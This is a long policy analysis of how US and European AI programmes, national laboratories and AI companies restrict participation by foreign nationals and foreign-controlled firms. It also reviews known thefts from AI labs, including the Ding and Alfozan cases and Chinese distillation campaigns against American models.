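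The contract's research-security articles bar anyone who takes part in what US law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, but none bars individuals for their citizenship. Project leaders must disclose their foreign connections and other funding, and each recipient must send the department a list of everyone on the project once a year. If the department sees a security risk, it can require a team to remove someone or limit their access to data, so it could keep a particular Chinese scientist off a project without having a rule against Chinese scientists. The recipient can't appeal against the result of the security review.

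The programme's computing platform, the American Science Cloud, similarly limits access to funded teams that the department has approved, according to its *Getting Started* instructions. Each user applies for an account, and after a review, the project's leader decides whether to admit them. The instructions do not include a citizenship test.

However, many Genesis projects involve a national laboratory. A first-phase team must include partners from at least two of three groups: the laboratories, industry, and universities or non-profits. If a Chinese citizen at an American university needs to enter a laboratory or use its non-public information, they must also meet the laboratory's rules.

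### Who can enter the national laboratories

The ban on citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran applies to three of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Even at those three, it may not cover the whole site. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* limits the ban to facilities, or parts of facilities, that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

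*Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose 2024) gives the National Ignition Facility at Livermore as an example of a site that supports both weapons work and open science. Congress's explanatory statement allows officials to partition such a facility when they decide which areas the ban covers. A Chinese physicist might then be able to work in one part of the building but not another.

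The secretary can waive the ban, and the statute also exempts international nuclear inspectors and people who exchange information with the United States under agreements on nuclear proliferation or terrorism. Visitors from a longer list of "sensitive" countries need a background review before they enter non-public areas. The review covers what the FBI and the intelligence agencies know about the person, and Congress wants it done within 15 days.

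Marco Rubio, then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a similar but wider ban covering all seventeen laboratories, but Congress did not adopt it and updated the screening process instead. The Biden administration thought even the narrower ban went too far, objecting that the government already screened visitors for threats (ExchangeMonitor, *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors*, 2024).

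At the other fourteen laboratories, a Chinese citizen can get in with approval. The Department of Energy's access order requires an enhanced review when someone from a "country of risk" wants to work on a restricted subject. A large exemption covers researchers who sign a user agreement to work at one of the department's shared facilities outside the weapons laboratories. These facilities include X-ray sources and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Exempt users still need ordinary approval, but they may avoid the under secretary's decision they would face as laboratory staff.

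The order also limits what people can do once they are inside. Only US citizens can approve access. Someone from a country of risk cannot host visitors from any country on the sensitive list, and needs a waiver to directly supervise a contractor's employee who has a security clearance.

### The campaign for a wider ban

Eleven Republican senators have asked the department to go further. In a letter of 13 January 2026, which Senator Tom Cotton's office published in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), they recommend a policy that would prohibit the laboratories from giving Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology". They argue that the presence of Chinese nationals could compromise the Genesis Mission.

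The senators do not think better vetting would be enough. They write that the department's counterintelligence office can't keep up with the number of people, that China hides their links to the Communist Party, and that Beijing can force even scientists without such links to hand over what they learn. These are reasons to doubt vetting, but the senators cite no cases in their letter and go well beyond these reasons when they refer to Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP".

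According to the letter, the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to laboratory sites, information or technologies in fiscal year 2024. The figure includes short-term visitors and people who only received information, not just staff. It covers all subjects, with no separate count for AI. It excludes permanent residents, who the senators estimate would add hundreds or perhaps thousands more.

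A second letter, from Cotton and Mike Lee alone, breaks down the figures for fiscal year 2025. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026) lists about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs held by Chinese nationals. The visits and assignments add up to 3,200, the same as the previous year's total. That may be a coincidence, or the earlier figure may have left out employees.

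The second letter adds that Chinese nationals used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. One person could account for many of those uses.

Other totals are higher. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee's figure of more than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens, out of about 40,000 foreigners, with access to the labs in fiscal year 2023. It also repeats a count of 28,028 Chinese nationals who visited between September 2021 and August 2024, or over 9,000 a year, but it calls these "trips", so the count may include some people more than once. Judging risk from any of these totals also requires knowing what the people had access to.

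The second letter, sent in June 2026, contains six questions for the department but no request for a ban. The questions include why Chinese nationals work in the laboratories at all, how many can access export-controlled technology, and whether the department plans to cap their numbers in unclassified research.

On 31 March, eleven weeks after the senators wrote to ask for a ban, the department issued its current access order, which keeps case-by-case approval for Chinese citizens at sites other than the weapons facilities. In a second letter in June, Cotton and Lee complained that the department had not substantially reduced the exposure.

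Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from it. Senators Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025, and Lee's office blames Democrats on the energy committee for blocking it. Representative Pat Harrigan is leading a House version, which AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists as introduced on 13 August 2026.

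The House bill would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all seventeen laboratories and revoke existing approvals. The secretary could make an exception after consulting the department's head of counterintelligence, if the benefits outweighed the risks to national security and the economy. The secretary would then have to tell Congress within 30 days. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

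The bill would reverse the default at the laboratories that do open science, where an official now has to find a reason to refuse a Chinese applicant or let the request drop. Officials would instead need a reason to admit one, and would have to explain it to Congress.

### Companies and their customers

AI companies also exclude some customers, mostly through their terms of sale. Customers do not get a model's weights, so these terms protect less than a laboratory's access rules do. They control who can use a model and who can collect its outputs for distillation.

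Most of these rules began as lists of places. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where customers may use its services, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from countries not on the list. Google has a similar list for Gemini developers. Neither list includes mainland China or Hong Kong. Under a rule based only on location, a Chinese company can still become a customer through a subsidiary in Singapore.

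Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025 by barring any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a region where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use its models to help China's military or to train competing models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

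Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a Singapore firm that wholly owns a start-up in California. Anthropic's rule bars the start-up, even though it is incorporated in the United States and may have only American staff. If the Beijing company owned 40 percent of the Singapore firm, the start-up would pass the 50 percent test. It might still fail the broader test of control, for example if the Beijing company could appoint most of the board. Anthropic has to trace shareholders to apply this rule, which is much harder than checking where a customer's internet traffic comes from.

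The rule applies to companies, not their employees. A Chinese citizen who works for an American-owned firm in California can use Anthropic's models at work.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered early access to Mythos 5, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. The model had reportedly found security flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. According to Mondaq, in April 2026 Anthropic let only the US government and a few dozen trusted cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies test it.

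A list of chosen partners excludes an uninvited bank in France as fully as one in China. It is simple to enforce because nobody has to determine who controls the companies left out. But an excluded organisation can't find out which requirement it failed, and the arrangement lets one company decide whose systems get repaired first. The restriction was also based on the model's danger rather than its users' nationality, at least until the Commerce Department added its own nationality rule in June.

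### Europe's research programme and Pax Silica

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, funds AI projects that bring together universities and companies from several countries. It has two kinds of rule that can exclude Chinese organisations.

The first is a direct ban. The programme's 2023–2024 plan barred organisations established in China from "innovation actions", which turn research into prototypes and test them for the market. They could not take part in any capacity, even as unpaid partners or subcontractors. The ban did not cover all of the programme's basic research, which suggests that the Commission was more worried about losing products than about sharing science.

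The second rule depends on who controls an organisation. The 2021 regulation that set up Horizon Europe lets the Commission limit particular calls for proposals to organisations from chosen countries when the EU's strategic interests or security are at stake. The Commission can also exclude organisations that are based in Europe but controlled from elsewhere. Such calls usually make an exception for an organisation if its host government accepts guarantees that its participation won't harm the EU's interests. A Chinese-owned robotics company in Germany could therefore take part if it satisfied the German authorities. The rule does not mention China, and it can also exclude American-owned companies.

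Both rules apply to organisations. A Chinese citizen employed by a Dutch university does not make the university ineligible.

Pax Silica has no rule excluding researchers by nationality, although it looks like an alliance against China. The United States launched the declaration in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Australia to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. The signatories intend to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but the declaration is not binding, and it does not create a joint AI project or specify who may work on one. China is not a signatory, but the declaration does not change a Chinese researcher's eligibility for a job or a grant.

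### The rules side by side

| Partnership | Level of restriction | Criterion | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission contracts | Organisations | Foreign entity | Waiver in limited circumstances |
| Genesis Mission contracts | Organisations | Incorporated solely in a country of concern, or under its ownership, control or direction | None in the article |
| Weapons laboratories | Individuals | Citizen or agent of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran | US citizens and permanent residents; nuclear inspectors; waiver certified to Congress |
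| Other national laboratories | Individuals | No ban; enhanced review for nationals of countries of risk on restricted subjects | Users of shared facilities skip the enhanced review |
| Anthropic's terms of sale | Companies | Control from an unsupported region, including ownership above 50 percent | None announced |
| OpenAI's and Google's country lists | Customers | Location | None for unlisted places |
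| Project Glasswing | Organisations | Anthropic's own selection | Not applicable |
| Horizon Europe innovation actions (2023–2024) | Organisations | Established in China | None in the general rule |
| Horizon Europe restricted calls | Organisations | Based in, or controlled from, an ineligible country | Guarantees that the host government accepts |

Only the weapons laboratories ban individuals because of their citizenship, under a law written to protect nuclear secrets. Nearly all the rules designed for AI apply to organisations, partly because a funder or seller deals with an organisation and may never learn who its employees are. Restricting organisations also fits the argument about relative power, which applies more directly to a company under Beijing's control than to an employee with a Chinese passport.

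Most of the government rules also let officials make exceptions. The secretary of energy can waive the weapons-laboratory ban, the department can excuse a foreign university, and a European government can vouch for a Chinese-owned company. An applicant's chances therefore depend on how willing officials are to make these exceptions, which may not be clear from the text of a rule.

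## What has been taken from AI labs, and how?

Rules about who may join an AI project assume that people and partners leak information. The public evidence is one engineer's conviction for stealing from Google, a pending criminal charge against a former OpenAI employee, some lawsuits between companies, a few leaks and break-ins, and many accusations of distillation.

The known cases are a skewed sample, probably with too many careless insiders and too few spies. An employee who copies files usually leaves traces on the employer's network, whereas a competent intelligence service tries to leave none. A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it. The cases are useful for checking whether a particular rule would have applied, but not for estimating how much rival states have taken in total.

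### How capabilities leave a lab

An insider, someone whose job gives them authorised access, can copy documents or code, record a meeting, or remember how a method works. Some insiders want money or a better job, and others act for a government, willingly or under pressure. Rules on employees' nationality address this route directly, but only for the people they cover.

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) ranks compromised insiders and hacking as the two most serious ways for China to take American labs' secrets. Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gave this assessment as testimony to a House committee. It is advocacy, but it collects much of the public information about hacking.

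Hackers can steal from a lab without working there. Mahmood describes a Chinese espionage group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI said in 2024 that the attempt had failed. In early 2023, a different hacker read an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of the company's designs, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. According to *The New York Times*, which reported the breach in July 2024, OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

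Mahmood also repeats a much more serious claim, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but names no specific theft. That may be because such thefts are secret, or because the insiders are guessing. A nationality rule would do little against hackers, though it might deprive them of a helper inside the lab who could tell them where to look.

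A lab can also lose material through the cloud companies, contractors and early customers it shares that material with. Two well-known leaks of model weights happened this way. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. Suppliers can also lose less valuable data. OpenAI said in November 2025 that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company.

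A lab's own hiring rules would not have prevented any of these leaks. A rule about partner companies could exclude any that a rival state controls, but nobody has suggested that a rival state controlled the partners in these cases. Limiting what any partner receives would have been more useful.

A competitor can also hire a lab's staff. This is usually legal, since people may take their skills to a new job. They may not take their employer's trade secrets, but the two are hard to separate when both are in someone's head. A nationality rule can prevent a person from learning a secret, but it does not affect where existing employees go next, and an American researcher is as free as anyone to join a competitor.

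Customers, or people pretending to be customers, carry out distillation, so the relevant rules are those about customers and the companies behind them.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The most complete account of an insider theft at an AI company comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to much of what he took.

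Ding copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The indictment counts more than 1,000 files with confidential information of any kind, while the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets.

The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines that house them, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. There is no mention of model weights. A thief could not have used this material to run Google's models, but could have used it to help build and operate the kind of data centre where they are trained. For a start-up, the software was probably more useful than the chip designs, because anyone with a large number of chips needs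 to make them work together.

Ding was involved with two Chinese start-ups during this period and told Google about neither. In June 2022, less than a month after the copying began, the head of a Beijing company called Rongshu emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google.

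He was open about the connection when he spoke to people in China. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group in November 2023 cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The next month he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai. Such plans offer money and other support to people who bring expertise to China. In his application, he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

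Google missed the copying for about nineteen months. In early December 2023, it noticed Ding moving more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Six days later, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google searched his earlier activity only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work in California. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

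On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Unlike trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. The Justice Department called Ding's conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI.

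On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the other seven, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that, at the time of the copying, Ding knew or intended that it would benefit the Chinese government.

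The dates in the indictment help explain the ruling. Prosecutors relied on Ding's talent-plan application, his presentation quoting Chinese AI policy, and a memo about selling to state bodies. All three date from November or December 2023, at least six months after the main period of copying ended. They are better evidence of what he hoped to do with Zhisuan by then than of why he started copying Google's files in 2022. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* adds that prosecutors had shown links to Chinese companies, which are not the same as the Chinese state.

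Ding's lawyers told the jury there was no evidence he had meant to use the documents to benefit even his own start-up, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted him of theft, and the judge thought the evidence supported the theft conviction.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing on 1 September, however, Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps the copying was systematic and the plans for using the material were feeble, which would fit the facts, but the two remarks are hard to reconcile completely.

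Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese news site Soha, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. His lawyers said that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might be deported.

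Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage verdicts.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

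People who want tighter restrictions often cite this case, and some of them overstate it. Four months before the acquittal, Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts, but the Justice Department press release cited for this claim doesn't mention intelligence officers. The finding that still stands is that Ding, an engineer, stole from his employer while setting up a competing business in China. If the business had succeeded, the theft could still have strengthened China relative to the United States, whether or not Ding was thinking about the Chinese government when he copied the files.

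Whether a nationality rule would have stopped Ding depends on how the rule treats permanent residents. A rule confined to "foreign persons", as US export law defines them, would not have covered him at the time of the thefts, because he got a green card in 2021, before they began. He presumably was a foreign person when Google hired him in 2019, so a ban on hiring foreign persons might have kept him out. A rule that only limited their access would have stopped applying to him once he had the green card. The Department of Energy's definition of a foreign national would have covered him throughout, as would a ban on all Chinese citizens with no exception for permanent residents.

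A rule about companies would not have helped, because neither start-up was Google's partner or customer. Ding's employment agreement already prohibited outside work related to Google's business, and he broke it in secret. His appearance at an investor conference exposed him, and somebody could have found it by checking his business activities instead of only asking him about them.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

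No court has yet decided the facts of the second case. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and has pleaded not guilty.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted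 the recordings.

If the allegation is true, the recorder would have picked up the conversations people have in this kind of room about unpublished research and plans. Such conversations could be very valuable, like the secrets that Amodei described as a few lines of code, and no one would need to access a server to get them.

In a memorandum filed just before a detention hearing on 19 October, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had been exchanging messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home to Saudi Arabia and join an AI initiative. They added that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days after his arrest, and that a Saudi military official had paid for the flight his wife and baby took without him, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The judge kept him in custody as a flight risk.

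In November they wrote that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with several people affiliated with the Saudi government. They also reported finding hundreds of audio files, including dozens from meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September, and said many of those might contain trade secrets. Alfozan denies stealing OpenAI's secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

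The government has not charged the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters with spying. Prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign government's agent. The judge, Alex Tse, then agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

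At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This may not be a contradiction, since Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* describes him as an engineering lead, and someone in that job could have a good deal of confidential material on a computer for ordinary reasons. To prove theft, prosecutors would have to show that he took or kept the material without permission and meant to use it for someone else's benefit. The messages about a job in Saudi Arabia could likewise be part of a plan to bring secrets home or recruitment of the kind that many AI researchers receive.

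Even if everything the prosecutors allege is true, a rule against hiring citizens of strategic rivals (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) would not have excluded Alfozan. Saudi Arabia is a partner of the United States, and Trump announced its designation as a major non-NATO ally in November 2025. The United States had the same problem with the F-35, where the security risk came from Turkey, a NATO ally.

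A rule about foreign persons would not have applied to Alfozan either, because he became a permanent resident in September 2020, nearly five years before he joined OpenAI. He had also applied for citizenship. Both he and Ding had green cards at the time of the conduct at issue, so only a rule excluding all non-citizens would have covered them both. Such a rule would also have excluded their Canadian and British colleagues.

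### Taking secrets to a competitor

Some accusations of theft at AI companies have no connection to a foreign state. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain the company's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

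Li's citizenship is irrelevant to the legal claim. It is also irrelevant to most of the harm, because the alleged beneficiary was OpenAI, another American company. xAI would object just as much to losing its methods to OpenAI as to a lab in Beijing. For the US government, however, a transfer between two American labs hardly changes the country's position relative to China. A lab that adopts a nationality rule mainly to protect its commercial secrets is therefore relying on a rule designed for a different problem.

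In an older case, Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, took thousands of files from Google's self-driving-car project before leaving in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to eighteen months in prison, six months more than Ding received for seven counts. Trump pardoned him in January 2021. A rule against nationals of rival states would not have covered Levandowski, and a rule against all foreigners would have covered him only if it treated dual nationals as foreign.

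Other cases allege a transfer to a rival. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three engineers in San Jose for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors allege that confidential data went to several unauthorised locations, including Iran. An indictment shows only what prosecutors believe they can prove. The data's destination also doesn't establish the citizenship of the accused, which is what a nationality rule would test.

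### Distillation in 2026

The largest transfers that American labs have publicly complained about in 2026 did not involve the labs' own employees. On 12 February, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. It said that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and written programs to collect its models' answers in bulk. According to Mahmood's summary, OpenAI also reported suspicious activity from several other large Chinese AI companies, some university laboratories, and Russia.

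OpenAI thought the methods had become more sophisticated. Early distillation mostly meant collecting answers to use as training examples. The newer campaigns also used OpenAI's models to filter training data and to replace the people who rate a model's answers. That last use matters because a strong model can produce ratings faster and more cheaply than people can.

Anthropic published more specific figures the same month, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, Moonshot on tool use and multi-step tasks, and MiniMax on programming and tool use. Google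 reported similar attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

The US State Department took up the accusations in the spring. It told its diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about the distillation of American models, in a message that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Collins's *Extraction and distillation*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless" and an attack on the progress of China's AI industry, according to Reuters' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*.

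DeepSeek had already given a partial answer. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, it said that the training data for V3, R1's base model, came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek denied adding such material on purpose. This could plausibly explain why V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood cites as evidence. It does not address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts.

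The accusations come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. But three American companies reported similar activity within a few weeks of each other, and Anthropic's description is detailed. Large-scale distillation probably took place. How much it helped the accused companies is much less clear, and Just Security acknowledges that this is hard to measure from outside.

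Mahmood thinks distillation helped Chinese labs a lot. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, and Mahmood argues that distillation would naturally produce such a steady gap, while independent innovation would be very unlikely to.

A steady gap between Chinese and American models can arise even without copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a Chinese lab with equally good methods but half the computing power of its American competitor would match each American model about eight months later.

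The real disadvantage is probably bigger than that. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, a little over five to one. If individual labs differed by the same ratio, the calculation would predict a gap of around nineteen months instead of seven. This is very rough, since a country's total capacity is a poor guide to how much its best lab uses on one model. Still, it suggests that something has helped Chinese labs keep up. Distillation is a reasonable candidate, as are smuggled chips, published American research and good engineering.

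People also dispute whether distillation is theft. Someone who uses a false identity to get around a company's terms of service has broken a contract and possibly a law on computer access. But the company sells such answers to any paying customer, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether they can be trade secrets. Just Security also discusses the charge that American labs are being hypocritical, since they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without the writers' permission.

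Anthropic already refuses customers under Chinese control, but the campaigns it described used fraudulent accounts to get past that kind of rule. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours. The ownership rule gives the company a reason to close such accounts but doesn't help much in finding them.

Just Security therefore proposes that the government penalise the labs behind the accounts. The government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuse licences for exports to them. If the distillation continued, it would cut the labs off from American cloud computing, impose sanctions on the people responsible and finally freeze the labs' assets. The proposal exempts talks on AI safety. Its author accepts that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. Such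 restrictions can also be hard to enforce, because Chinese companies on the list have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on as before.

### The cases side by side

The entries for Alfozan, Li and distillation describe allegations. The last column covers only restrictions based on nationality, ownership or access, because ordinary trade-secret law applies regardless of the thief's citizenship.

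| Case | Status of the person | Material | Who benefited | Kind of rule that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chinese citizen; permanent resident from 2021 | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | Ding's start-up, now defunct; no proof of intent to benefit the Chinese state at the time | Ban on Chinese citizens that includes permanent residents; a foreign-person rule only until 2021 |
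| Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi citizen; permanent resident from 2020 | Recordings of meetings | Nobody identified | Ban on all non-citizens; not a list of rivals |
| Li, xAI | Not at issue in the lawsuit | Files about Grok | OpenAI, according to xAI | None aimed at rival states' companies, since OpenAI is American |
| Levandowski, Google | French-American | Files on self-driving cars | His start-up, then Uber | None, unless it covered dual nationals |
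| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Outside hacker | Staff discussions of designs | Unknown | None |
| LLaMA and Mistral leaks | People outside the lab; citizenship unknown | Model weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Limits on what partners receive |
| Distillation campaigns | Customers with fraudulent accounts | Models' answers | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Anthropic | Restrictions on companies by location or ownership |

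## Is nationality a good guide to who will steal?

A lab can't tell which employees mean to steal, so a hiring rule has to rely on something the lab can observe. Nationality is useful only if citizens of the rival state are more likely to steal than other staff, and by enough to justify turning away the many who never would. Nobody can estimate that difference from the cases of Ding and Alfozan alone.

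The better arguments for restrictions rest on the pressure that the Chinese state can put on its citizens and the rewards it can offer them, not on Chinese engineers being less honest than anyone else.

### The duty to help Chinese intelligence

Supporters of restrictions often start with the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), passed that June. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help, and Article 10 has them work at home and abroad. Someone who obstructs them can face up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

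People disagree about how far China's National Intelligence Law goes. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, adopts the strongest reading, that China announced it would compel its citizens and companies to steal the rest of the world's secrets. The law doesn't mention stealing, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals. Gu Bin, an academic in Beijing, has argued that foreigners often misunderstand Article 7 and exaggerate the Communist Party's influence on companies. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats this defence as an attempt to reassure foreigners about a dangerous law.

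The safeguards in China's National Intelligence Law look weak. Tanner (2017) explains in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that China's earlier counterespionage law mainly required citizens to help stop foreign spies, whereas the new law requires them to help gather intelligence. The new law doesn't define intelligence work or distinguish obstructing the intelligence agencies from failing to help them. Citizens can report abuses, but Tanner found no stated right to refuse a request and no procedure for suspending an improper one.

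*Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, concludes that the duty in Article 7 also covers Chinese citizens living abroad. But Carlsson thinks the law changed little for them in practice, because people already found it very hard to refuse the Chinese authorities. If this is right, repealing Article 7 would not make a Chinese engineer in California safer to employ. The risk the engineer poses depends much more on whether officials can reach something the engineer cares about.

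### Relatives, rewards and passports

Relatives in China are the most obvious means Chinese officials have of putting pressure on someone abroad. Matthew Olsen, then head of the US Justice Department's national security division, said in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), that Chinese officials took part in Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force certain people to return to China. Prosecutors alleged that operatives threatened one target's daughter over social media. The operatives also brought the target's elderly father to the United States to warn that the family would suffer if the target didn't return.

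Fox Hunt aimed to get people to return, so it isn't evidence that officials commonly use such threats to obtain trade secrets. But it makes the threats credible, and an engineer who has seen someone else threatened this way may give in to a much milder request.

Citizenship is only a rough guide to who is exposed to this kind of pressure. Carlsson points out that family or property in China can give the authorities leverage over someone who isn't a Chinese citizen. Chen, the imagined naturalised American, would be easier to pressure than Lin, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, if Chen's parents lived in Shanghai and Lin's had moved to California. The authorities may also not accept that someone has given up Chinese citizenship. They claim that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, took back his Chinese citizenship, which Sweden disputes. Still, a lab's Chinese employees are more likely than its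 other employees to have close family in China, so nationality is some evidence of exposure.

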